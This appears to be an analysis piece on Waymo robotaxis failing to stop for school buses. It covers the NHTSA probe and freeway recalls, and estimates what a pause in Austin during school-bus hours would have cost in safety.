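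Five human drivers passed the same bus. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. That may be true, but each of the five drivers made a separate decision, while a fault in Waymo's software can recur in thousands of cars until the company corrects it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.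 Schools were closed for part of that time.

### What a targeted restriction would cost

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when pupils use the buses, and repeated the request in January. Based on Waymo's figures, withdrawing the whole fleet for the nine weeks between the faulty release and the fix would have removed about 18 million miles of driving. If people had driven those miles instead, they would have had three or four more serious-injury crashes than Waymo's cars, at the rates on the dashboard.

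Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles. If a tenth of those Austin miles are driven during school-bus hours, pausing service there during those hours would have removed about 140,000 miles over the nine weeks and led to about 0.02 additional serious-injury crashes. Saving lives is therefore a strong reason not to withdraw the fleet, but a weak reason not to pause it during those hours.

Waymo accepted a restriction of this kind for freeways. California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls that month. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision and concerns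 intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand.

Both situations were foreseeable. In 2025, Waymo's criteria for choosing rare scenes already included road closures at construction sites and people in uniform directing traffic.
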